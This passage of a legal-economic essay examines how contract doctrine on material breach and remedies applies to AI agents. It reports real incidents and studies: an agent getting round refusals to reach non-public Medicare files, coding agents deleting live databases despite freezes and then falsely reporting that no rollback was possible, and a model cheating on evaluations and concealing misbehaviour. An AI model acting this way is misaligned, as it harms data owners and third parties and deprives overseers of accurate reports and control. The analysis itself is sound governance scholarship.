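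The test gives people little help when they must decide how to act. Eric Andersen, a law professor quoted in the chapter, complained in 1988 that the five circumstances resemble a list of ingredients without a recipe. He argued that the people who most need to know what a material breach is are those deciding what to do when a deal goes wrong. Damages make up for performance that has fallen due, he reasoned, while termination protects the victim's interest in performance still to come. He therefore proposed a forward-looking test, under which a breach is material only when ending the contract would protect that interest without imposing needless costs on the other side.

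Andersen's version suits a working agent better than the Restatement's list does. If an agent replaces the library that the plan named, the company can ask what the swap suggests about the remaining steps. The agent may treat every name in the plan as optional, which would hardly matter if the next step is to rename some columns but would matter a good deal if it is to send files to a named recipient.

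Suspending an AI agent also carries a different risk from suspending a contractor. A contractor can sue an owner who wrongly stops the work, but an agent has no claim, so the principal bears most of the loss from a mistaken stop. That loss includes the delay, the fees already spent, and any harm from leaving the work unfinished. For example, a database left halfway between two servers may be worse than either the old one or the new one. The principal therefore has a reason to avoid mistaken stops even without a legal penalty. If the developer's automatic monitor halts the agent, however, the loss falls on a principal who did not make the decision, and whether the developer owes the principal anything is a question of liability.

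A company has less incentive to stop its agent when the possible harm falls on outsiders. If it pauses a transfer of its customer records, it bears all of the delay, but it would bear only part of the harm from disclosure, so it has a reason to let the agent carry on too long. Contract law penalizes a party for stopping wrongly, which discourages it from walking away too quickly, but with AI agents the more worrying mistake may be stopping too late.

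Assurance is harder to apply to AI agents than suspension. A builder who promises to finish on time stands to lose money and reputation by finishing late, and an insurer's bond may also back the promise. An agent that promises to check the copy before deleting anything loses nothing if the promise turns out to be false. An adequate assurance would therefore have to be evidence or a restriction. The company might compare a sample of converted records with the originals, or remove the agent's power to delete until somebody has done so.

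### From June to September

All of these remedies require somebody to notice that something is wrong. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal model, without the usual safeguards of its public models, on questions about public spending on medicine. An agent running on the model failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body, so it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got round the refusals and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI later reported finding no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

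The table lists the events of the incident in Australian time. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the act |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4 to 5 am | The agent reaches non-public files | 0 |
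| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

It was 18 June in the United States when the act took place, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the email 84 days after that date.

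OpenAI, whose researchers had set the task, did not record the incident until more than half of the delay had passed. It found the incident in a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Waiting to judge conduct saves money because most conduct never needs judging, but nobody may look at the harmful cases until another incident prompts a search.

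The next 29 days, between discovery and notice, show a problem with borrowing a court's methods. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Courts do much the same, and people generally admire them for it. But Services Australia could not close the weakness while it waited for OpenAI to finish investigating. OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, went further at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where he said the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). On that view, the duty to report has to begin before anyone has decided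 how much the incident matters.

Kwon also promised immediate notice of breaches, regular updates and more monitoring during training. Dave Orr, the head of safeguards at Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice within days or sooner. That would be a large improvement for a government that has to repair a website, but it is still slow compared with how fast an agent can act. An agent that acts once every ten seconds would take 8,640 actions a day. One standard American construction form requires an owner to give seven days' notice before ending the contract, and the same agent would take more than 60,000 actions in that time.

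The agent's speed alone doesn't make the materiality test unworkable, because a second AI system could watch the agent and apply the test just as fast. A principal can also pause software far more quickly than an owner can clear a building site. But this monitor would lack what makes a court's judgment good. It would have to decide before the outcome is known, without hearing the other side and perhaps without knowing why the principal wrote the plan as it did. Much like the owners in Missouri, it would be predicting what a later judge would decide.

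Even those who judged the Medicare incident afterward did not agree about it. Services Australia rated its impact as low. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor", while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and stressed that the agent had not accepted the portal's refusals. Marles used much the same language as Albanese on another occasion, so they probably agreed about the facts. Marles was weighing the small loss of benefit under section 241(a), and Albanese the bad conduct under (e), if a machine's conduct can count there at all. Section 241 does not settle which should prevail, and the question remained open after three months.

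### What a record can prove

The usual problem with proof in contracts is that some conduct is observable but not verifiable, meaning that the parties can see it but can't easily prove it in court. A restaurant owner, for example, can see that a cook has stopped caring about the food but would struggle to prove it.

AI agents often present the reverse difficulty, because software can log every file an agent opens, so its actions may be verifiable long before any person observes them. OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare incident in August because its records went back to June. Services Australia could then search its own logs to check whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI reported, which is better evidence than many building disputes produce. More records would have shortened the first 54 days only if a person or program had been checking them for the right thing.

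A log of actions is weaker evidence of the agent's reasons, which a judge would want to know when assessing good faith, the fifth circumstance. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text can appear to show good or bad faith. Its value as evidence depends on how the developer trained the model. The research group METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June and counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train against the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a forbidden plan, the model might learn to pursue the plan without mentioning it, and a judge who later read the reasoning would see no sign of bad faith.

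METR also praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal deployments, which had revealed relevant incidents. It published that assessment on 26 June, eight days after the Medicare incident and several weeks before OpenAI is known to have recorded it. This delay doesn't contradict METR's assessment, because the Medicare agent was working in a test and METR was describing models at work inside the company. But a record of caught misbehaviour can reassure people only about activity that was monitored.

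The same evaluation shows that a complete record can leave the quality of a performance in dispute. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the agent completes half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can run. In some attempts the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. METR detected this more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

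| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | METR considers its tasks unreliable in this range |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. Counting cheating as failure resembles a rule that any breach of the method forfeits the price, while counting it as success resembles judging a house only by whether it stands. Discarding the attempts is not neutral, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and it relied partly on other test results from OpenAI to conclude that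 the model was not far beyond its competitors.

A court could treat one disallowed shortcut as trivial and another as serious enough to fail the attempt, whereas METR's standard method fails both. It would also ask how clear the instructions were, and METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. But judging each attempt this way takes time, and METR had strong reasons to classify every attempt in the same way. The size of the result shows how much then depends on the classification, which someone must choose before seeing how it affects the score.

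### The agent as judge of its own deviations

A principal who wants fewer questions might tell the agent to report only material deviations. The agent must then judge whether its own deviations are material, and the principal hears only about those it judges to be so. Contract law rarely leaves that judgment to the party at fault. The other party complains, and if the two cannot agree, a court decides.

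This might be tolerable if the agent's mistakes were random. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent deviates 1,000 times, that ten of the deviations are material, and that it misclassifies 5 per cent of both the material and the immaterial ones. On average, the principal would receive about 59 reports instead of 1,000 and miss 0.5 material deviations, which most managers would accept.

However, the mistakes are unlikely to be random. If an agent replaces the named library because it wrongly concludes that the two are equivalent, it will wrongly classify the replacement as immaterial for the same reason. The agent is therefore least likely to report the material deviations that come from misunderstanding what the principal wanted. In the invented example, if such misunderstandings caused eight of the ten, the principal might hear about only two.

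Dishonesty would make this worse. METR saw the model conceal misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another instance of the model to hide evidence. Although these findings don't establish how often agents conceal deviations in ordinary work, they do mean that a principal shouldn't treat an agent's silence as evidence that nothing material happened.

A better instruction could have the agent record every departure it recognises in plain terms ("deleted the backup at 14.05; check not yet run") and leave a person or a separate program to decide which entries matter. The agent can't record a deviation it doesn't notice, so the separate program should also compare the plan with the log of actions. Keeping the agent out of the assessment would be a small change with a large benefit, though the principal would have to pay somebody to read the entries or trust the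 program that sorts them.

OpenAI also has to sort cases of misbehaviour by its models before publicising them. The framework it published on 16 September has several tracks, and according to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track". Some delay in the public announcement is reasonable, because publishing a weakness before anybody has repaired it would help attackers. But the affected party needs to know at once, however minor the developer thinks the incident is.

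### When the same choice recurs

The materiality test is a standard, a legal command that gets much of its content only when someone applies it to past conduct. A duty to drive reasonably is a standard, whereas a speed limit is a rule, whose content is fixed in advance. Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone must work out their content beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, because people must predict how a judge will interpret them and the judge must then interpret them. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them.

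It follows that frequency matters. For conduct that occurs once in a decade, writing a detailed rule would mostly be a waste, and a standard lets a court work out the answer if the case ever arises. For conduct that occurs every day, working out the answer once is cheaper. If a rule costs F to create and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs s each time (including the occasional dispute), then over n occasions the rule is cheaper when

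F < n(s − r).

With invented figures of $3,000 for F, $2 for s and 50 cents for r, the rule pays for itself after 2,000 occasions. A company that moves one database a year would never reach that number, but a provider whose agents face the same choice 100 times a day would reach it in 20 days.

Repetition also affects whether small deviations are worth tolerating. In the earlier example, an uncovered loss of $10 did not justify a question that cost $20. But if the same occasion arose 100 times a day and the deviation went unjudged for 83 days, as long as the Medicare incident went unreported, it would recur 8,300 times and leave $83,000 uncovered. If the occasions are alike, one $20 answer would apply to all of them. Builders who misunderstand a specification will do so in different ways, but copies of one agent may all make the same mistake until somebody corrects it.

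Rules cover some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. A ban on sending customer records to any firm not named in the plan would stop a harmless transfer to the company's own subsidiary. It might also permit a summary from which a reader could identify half the customers. Kaplow points out that the choice between rules and standards is separate from the choice between simple and complicated law. A rule can have forty exceptions and still have its content fixed in advance. Detailed rules are more practical for agents than for people, because software can easily check forty exceptions that human workers would struggle to remember.

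A rule still needs enforcement. The Medicare portal made clear that access was not acceptable by refusing it, and the agent found another way in. Specifying a command beforehand removes uncertainty about what it requires but does little to stop an agent from working around it, which is one reason to consider requiring approval before the agent acts.

### What later judgment can still do

A standard applied afterwards may well remain the best choice for work that is unusual and easy to correct. Its greater value is in guiding later jobs. A principal who reviews a disputed deviation can record the decision and the reasons for it, and over time these decisions become a body of precedent. Arthur Corbin, a leading American writer on contracts, warned that precedents on material breach are dangerous because circumstances vary so much from case to case. That warning has less force when copies of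 an agent face nearly the same choice thousands of times. Each decision can then become a rule that reaches every copy at once, whereas builders have to hear about a case and remember it.

Even if the prospect of later judgment does not make an agent careful, developers can also use the judgments to train the next version to behave differently. But the model may learn to hide its deviations instead of avoiding them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on examining whether training may suppress evidence of worse problems. In its June evaluation, METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade monitoring. A fall in reported deviations after retraining could mean that the model deviates less or that it hides deviations better, so a developer would need some independent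 way to check what the model does when it appears to be unobserved.

Narrowing permissions is more dependable because it doesn't rely on what the agent has learned. After the backup incident, the company could withhold permission to delete until a separate program has checked the copy. After the Medicare case, Services Australia took the portal offline, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site. Changes like these can follow a slow, careful judgment and still take effect before the next agent begins work.

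## What if the harm cannot be paid for or undone?

Taking away an agent's permission to send files protects only the customer records it has not yet sent. For harm that has already happened, contract law relies on money and repair. Two of the five circumstances in section 241 of the Restatement cover these remedies, with (b) considering how well damages would compensate the injured party and (d) how likely the party at fault is to cure the failure.

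The test can still classify harm that cannot be paid for or undone. For example, the disclosure of the customer records counts as material. But that finding would hardly help the company, because stopping the work does not retrieve the records, and we have assumed that no damages would be adequate.

Cure has a similar limit. Lawrence's *Cure After Breach of Contract Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1986) traces how American law came to allow a second attempt. Traditionally, a material breach let the injured party cancel at once, and most courts recognised no right to cure unless the contract gave one. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings, gave sellers of goods such a right, and the Restatement extended the idea to contracts in general. Lawrence argues that the right to cure is meant to give people what they expected while avoiding waste. A party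 that cures owes less in damages and keeps the contract. But cure works only if a second attempt can deliver what the first did not, as when an installer replaces a faulty boiler. It cannot make disclosed information secret again.

### Two ways to price a defect

Even when money can help, someone has to work out how much. In the pipe case, Cardozo had to choose between measuring damages by the cost of putting the work right, called the cost of completion, and measuring them by the difference in value.

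The cost of doing the promised work can differ greatly from the market value it would add. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal*, a 1962 Oklahoma case, a company strip-mined a farm and broke its promise to restore the land to usable shape, which the owners had bargained for. The restoration would have cost about $29,000, nearly a hundred times the $300 it would have added to the farm's market value. A jury awarded the owners $5,000, but the state's supreme court cut that to $300.

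This kind of gap arises when an owner wants something that the market doesn't pay for. Suppose the company discovers the substituted library months after the migration, when restoring the original would cost $6,000. A buyer would pay the same for the database with either library, so the substitution didn't reduce its market value. The company lost roughly nothing if it specified the original only because the name was familiar, but closer to $6,000 if its security staff had reviewed that library.

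Neither measure works for the records that went to the cleaning service. Nobody can make those records private again, so there is no cost of completion to calculate. The cleaned database may even be worth more than the one promised in the plan, which would make the difference in value negative.

### A price or a veto

A court that finds money inadequate can order the party at fault to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. Land is the usual example, since no sum can buy the same plot somewhere else. American courts treat the remedy as an exception. The Restatement, which Lawrence cites, says that contract remedies traditionally aim to compensate people for broken promises rather than compel anyone to keep them, and that courts do not order specific performance where damages are an adequate substitute.

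A court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or refrain from it, before the damage occurs. To get one before trial, a claimant generally has to show that it would otherwise probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money awarded later could not compensate for. A company might get an injunction to stop a former employee from publishing its secret formula, but an order issued after publication would protect little.

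Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave a general account of when the law sets a price and when it grants a veto. They call an interest that the law protects an entitlement. Under a property rule, anybody who wants the entitlement has to buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, anybody may take or destroy the entitlement if they pay a value that a court or another public body sets. (Some entitlements are inalienable, which means that the holder may not sell them even if he wants to.)

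The choice matters most when the holder's own valuation is unusual. In one of their examples, a landowner claims that his plot is worth $12,000 to him, although several neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. A government that takes the land for a park can't tell whether he is attached to the place or holding out for more money, so it pays the market value. If he was telling the truth, he loses $2,000.

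Vetoes, however, are impractical when many people hold them. A driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone he might run over, so accident law lets him drive and pay for the harm he causes. Calabresi and Melamed argue that a thief is different because he knows what he is going to take and from whom, so he could have made an offer. His willingness to pay a court's estimate afterwards does not show that the thing was worth more to him than to its owner. The law therefore adds a penalty to the value of what he took, to stop people from overriding others' vetoes and paying afterwards whenever it suits them.

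Damages for breach of contract work as a liability rule. A builder who installs the wrong pipe in effect takes the owner's choice of pipe and pays a price set by the court. Judge McLaughlin's dissent in Jacob & Youngs v. Kent would have given the owner something closer to a veto. An agent that knowingly sends records to an outside firm resembles a thief, because it could have asked first, while one that deletes the wrong file because two names look alike is closer to a driver who causes an accident. On this reasoning, a principal should accept compensation when the agent makes a mistake but insist on a veto over what it does knowingly, at least where only the principal can judge the value of what is at stake.

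A veto needs a means of enforcement, though. People obey injunctions partly because a judge can fine or jail them, but neither threat deters an AI agent. The nearest equivalent in software is a technical block, such as an account that cannot send files outside the company until the principal unlocks it.

### What somebody can restore

Blocking everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so a principal needs to know which deviations money or repair can still remedy. The table sorts deviations, including the three from the migration, by what someone can restore.

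| Can anybody undo it? | Examples | What restoring takes | Deviation in the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A change to code under version control, which is software that keeps every earlier version | Minutes, if nothing else depends on the change yet | The substituted library |
| Yes, at a cost | A deleted database with a backup | Hours or days of lost service, plus whatever people entered after the backup | The early deletion of the old backup, if the company can rebuild any missing records from other sources |
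| No | Disclosed data, sent messages, physical injury | Nothing restores the earlier state, though prompt action may limit the damage | The records sent to the cleaning service, and the deleted backup if nobody can rebuild what is missing |

The deleted backup appears twice because how it is classified depends on facts other than the deletion. Two well-documented incidents show how hard it can be to establish those facts at the time.

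### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that a "code and action freeze" was in force, which prohibited any change to live systems, and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent still wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

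The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, in which he wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual but also reports that he got the data back. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, had already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

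Under circumstance (d), a court judging the likelihood of cure takes account of reasonable assurances from the party at fault. A principal who relied on the agent's word would have put that likelihood at zero, but a day later the failure had been cured. Lemkin told Fortune that he had learned to challenge such statements. He was lucky that the agent's false statement was pessimistic and that he tried the rollback anyway. An agent that wrongly reports a sound backup could do much more damage, because its principal might let it carry on.

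Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback systems and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Separate databases come closer to a veto that an agent cannot ignore. The freeze had been only an instruction, and according to Lemkin's posts the agent broke it again on 20 July.

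The second case concerns PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. An agent from the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. According to Railway, which hosted the data, the agent found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole account and used it to delete the storage volume holding the live database (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

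The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS founder Jer Crane, quoted in Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and three months of reservations appeared to be gone. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the database or any backups, but had restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Restoring the data did not undo the rental firms' lost weekend, so in contract terms it was a cure that still left damages to pay.

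A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API, the interface through which programs send commands, took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a volume, and a Railway employee told them in a support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. But in another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS and learned that the two situations were very different.

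A principal can't tell from the wording of an approved plan how serious a deletion would be, and would have to ask the host or, better, practise restoring the data before the agent starts. Describing forbidden acts by their technical name is also risky. The PocketOS agent later admitted breaking a rule, quoted by the accountancy body ICAEW, that banned destructive or irreversible "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule didn't cover the deletion, because git is a version-control program and the agent deleted the data through a call to Railway's API.

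### Do higher stakes make agents more careful?

Incidents like these don't show how often agents cause such damage, because nobody counts the databases that agents leave alone. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority in a simulated environment. They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks and specified for each one the instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions the principal had not authorised. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum about an error but not post there. In the run they describe, the agent published sensitive code in a reply.

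Zhang and colleagues tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software setups, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of runs, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. The researchers also compared matched tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action would do direct harm. Agents took the action in 17.9 per cent of runs when it would do direct harm and in 20.8 per cent when it would not.

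A judge applying section 241 would care a good deal about that difference, but the agents' behaviour barely reflected it. The comparison is limited because direct harm is not the same as irreversible harm. The researchers also deliberately put the agents under pressure, so the 19.2 per cent figure is not an estimate for ordinary office work. Still, the comparison gives a principal little reason to assume that an agent careless about small things will take more care when the stakes are high.

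The same experiment offers some support for vetoes. Agents that consulted the simulated principal before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that did not. The simulated principal refused any unauthorised step that an agent proposed, so asking could directly prevent a violation. But the agents chose whether to ask, and those that asked may have been more careful in other ways.

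In coding work, at least, destruction is easy to provoke. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) is a set of 150 test cases, drawn from a larger pool, in which coding agents did unintended harm. Agents deleted, wiped or truncated data in 51.3 per cent of the cases and reached beyond the intended files in 58.0 per cent, with many cases in more than one category. Because the cases were selected, these figures show the kinds of harm that testers could elicit, not how often agents cause it. In one case, an agent opened its files to every user on the machine because the task called for no access problems among teammates. That setting can be reversed in a second, but reversing it does not cure the harm if a stranger has already copied the files.

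### What a rollback leaves behind

If agents don't reliably avoid harmful steps, the next defence is to undo them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for software that supervises agents, defines rollback as returning the agent to a saved checkpoint and then carrying out a compensating action, if one is available, for every later step that had an effect elsewhere. A refund compensates for a payment, but people who read a mistaken email will still remember it after a correction is sent.

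Even inside a single system, restoring an earlier state can erase changes worth keeping. Replit's rollback discarded every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. If a shop takes 400 orders between the checkpoint and the discovery of a fault, rolling back erases those orders along with the fault.

The alternative is a local rollback, which undoes the faulty step and keeps the later work. *DART* (2026), which tested a recovery method for agents in three domains, points out that software may be able to restore an earlier state even when that state no longer fits the work built on it. In the migration, suppose the agent gives every customer a new number and the billing system then prints those numbers on invoices. Undoing only the numbering is technically easy, but the invoices would then carry customer numbers that no longer exist.

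A rollback can also repeat the harm. Many online services guard against duplicate payments by recognising a request they have already received, which works if a program repeats its commands exactly. *ACRFence* (2026) reports experiments in which agents that resumed from a checkpoint issued different commands than before, which the checks for duplicates missed. An agent that paid a supplier before returning to a checkpoint might therefore pay the supplier again. Contract law assumes that a failed cure leaves the injured party roughly where it was, but a failed rollback could leave it worse off.

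### Five dollars, ten thousand times

Some losses are never repaired because each one is too small to be worth pursuing. Suppose an agent chooses a delivery option that costs $5 more than the plan allowed. No court would call that a material breach, and no sensible principal would pay $20 to be asked about it. Over 10,000 runs, the same choice costs $50,000, although each run passes the test on its own.

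The loss reaches $50,000 because copies of the same agent make the same mistake in the same direction. If each run were independently and equally likely to cost $5 too much or $5 too little, the errors would mostly cancel. Their total would have a standard deviation of $5 × √10,000, which is $500, so it would usually be within about $1,000 of zero.

Contract law can add up small defects within one contract. Under the Uniform Commercial Code's rule for goods that arrive in instalments, which Lawrence describes, a buyer can reject a single instalment only if the defect substantially impairs its value and the seller cannot cure it. But the buyer can cancel the whole contract if defects in one or more instalments substantially impair its value. That rule would suit the 10,000 runs if they all belonged to one approved plan. If the principal approves each run separately, there is no larger plan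 to measure the losses against. And if 10,000 different principals lose $5 each, probably none of them will complain.

A principal with many runs can solve its own part of the problem by treating them as one plan with one allowance for deviations. If the allowance were $500, the agent would have to stop after 100 runs.

A dollar allowance does not help with disclosures. One run may reveal a customer's postcode, another her date of birth and another her employer. Each fact fits thousands of people, but together they may well identify her. Nobody can take back the three facts once they are revealed, whereas refunding $5 ten thousand times would be tedious but possible.

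### Where repair works

A defender of the contract model could reply that all of this counts against certain actions, not against AI agents, and would be largely right. Inside a well-kept system, software suits the model better than houses do. Kent's pipes were behind finished walls, but an engineer can restore yesterday's code in minutes. Railway's staged changes go further, because even a staged edit that removes a database has no effect until someone has had the chance to review it and deploys it. The 48-hour delay on deletions works much like a period for cure. With tools like these, a principal can let the agent deviate, then keep what is good in the result and reverse the rest, which is roughly what substantial performance was supposed to achieve.

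The period for cure must be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the harm. Crane was watching when his database disappeared, so 48 hours would have been enough. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare incident. With a 48-hour period, a deletion that went unnoticed for 54 days would have become final more than seven weeks before anyone noticed it.

People and companies also do irreversible things without AI agents. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the data that a $124 billion Australian fund had stored with it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) explains that copies in other regions did not prevent the loss, and that only a backup held with another company saved the fund's data. Similarly, if a human contractor emails the customer file to the wrong firm, the owner can claim damages but cannot make the file secret again.

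The important distinction is therefore between actions that somebody can undo in time and actions that nobody can, whether a person or an agent takes them. An agent may slip from the first kind to the second more easily than a person would, since the PocketOS agent went from repairing a test system to deleting a live one with a single command. That is a reason to sort an agent's actions by whether they can be undone, rather than to distrust them all equally. The same agent could have a contractor's latitude when it edits code but need permission for every message it sends outside the company.

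## Who can be held to answer when an AI agent deviates?

A contractor with that much latitude also has something to lose by abusing it. When Jacob & Youngs finished George Kent's house, Kent had not yet paid $3,483.46 of the price. Under the doctrine of material breach, he could keep the money if the house was seriously wrong, but the firm would not forfeit it over a trivial mistake. An AI agent owns nothing, nobody can sue it and nobody owes it a price, so its principal has no payment to withhold.

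### Is there less reason for leniency?

Cardozo argued for leniency partly to prevent forfeiture. That reason doesn't apply to an AI agent, because the agent loses no money when it is stopped. The principal therefore doesn't have to tolerate a deviation out of fairness to the agent.

The principal still loses when useful work stops, but unlike a builder's forfeiture, that loss doesn't necessarily grow as the work nears completion. The work already done matters only if stopping would waste it. Suppose an agent swaps the library nine hours into a ten-hour migration. If an engineer can take over for $150, stopping costs $150 and causes some delay, about the same as it would have after one hour. If someone would have to restart the migration, the nine hours of work are a good reason to let the agent continue. But the agent might delete the old backup in the tenth hour, in which case stopping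 it could be well worth the wasted work.

The agent gains and loses nothing however its work is sold, but a vendor that sells the work at a fixed price does risk forfeiture. A vendor that charges $4,000 for a finished migration could lose the $4,000 because the agent used a harmless library that wasn't in the plan, and a court could protect the vendor as Cardozo protected the builder. The materiality test works normally there because the dispute is between two companies. If the vendor charges for computing time instead, the customer may have paid before anyone finds the deviation, and would have to sue to get the money back.

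### Does delegation need a court?

Economists have studied delegation for decades in the principal-agent literature, which concerns people who hire someone whose knowledge and actions they can't fully observe. The person they hire can exploit that to collect an agency rent, a gain beyond the pay needed to get the job done.

The economist Robin Hanson used this literature to argue that AI agents are not an exceptional danger. His Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responded to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described people gradually losing control to AI systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. Hanson replied that economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. He added that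 their models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still produce only modest losses. As an example, he described a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and argued that the child would not obviously be worse off for choosing abler ones.

But the young monarch has courts and guards. Most principal-agent models likewise assume that a court will enforce whatever contract the parties write, so the modest losses they find apply to cases where a breach has consequences. They also tend to assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Because the models assume these conditions, they can't show that delegation stays safe when the conditions fail. Hanson puts the burden of argument on anyone who claims that AI agents are a special case, and considers it too easy to dismiss a theory for resting on assumptions. That complaint is fair in general, but the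 burden is easy to meet on enforceability, since no court can collect from an agent that owns nothing.

A better defence of Hanson is that the "contract" with an AI agent is the agent's motivation rather than a legal document. A developer trains the system to pursue certain ends, and a system that really pursues them will carry out the terms without the threat of a lawsuit. This seems right about where most control over an agent comes from. But a court is useful partly because it is separate from the party it judges. If training has gone slightly wrong, the same fault that causes a deviation also removes the agent's reason to avoid it. The internal penalties that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose have this weakness. The developer also writes this contract, and the principal, who can approve a plan, can't retrain the model when the agent departs from it.

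The continued use of AI agents doesn't prove that their contracts are enforceable. The argument that it does assumes people would stop using agents whose contracts they couldn't enforce, but users don't always notice the harm or bear it themselves. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what its agent had done, and the portal belonged to a government that had never asked for the agent's services.

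Economists have also studied contracts that both sides keep, without a court enforcing them, because they want to continue doing business with each other. The risk of losing future business can influence a vendor that wants its customers to renew, but it is hard to see how it would influence an agent that stops running when the job ends.

### Incentives, monitoring and penalties

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) examines the conventional ways of controlling an agent and finds difficulties with each. A principal can offer incentives before the work starts, such as a share of the profit, but AI agents don't necessarily care about money, and giving them a financial interest might make matters worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program built to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Building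 such a program would create the kind of conflict that the law of agency exists largely to control.

The principal can monitor the agent while it works, but Kolt doubts that people can keep up with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. Kolt also notes that AI monitors may have the same faults as the AI systems they watch. Even good monitoring only identifies a problem, and somebody still has to act on it.

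A person who deviates can face dismissal, damages or prison, and a bad reputation. An AI agent that doesn't value money or freedom has no reason to fear losing them, and training it to value its freedom would give it a reason to resist being switched off. Dismissal is still possible, although Kolt warns that it may be expensive when much depends on the agent. Switching off an agent prevents its next deviation whether or not it cares, but the prospect of being switched off may not deter the first one.

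Kolt also argues that incentives often target the wrong fault. An executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has bad motives, whereas an AI agent that gives a customer the wrong information may simply be unable to handle the case. If so, penalizing the agent would do little good even if it tried to avoid the penalty. The firm that trained or sold the agent can test it on such cases and retrain it, so penalizing the firm might help a good deal.

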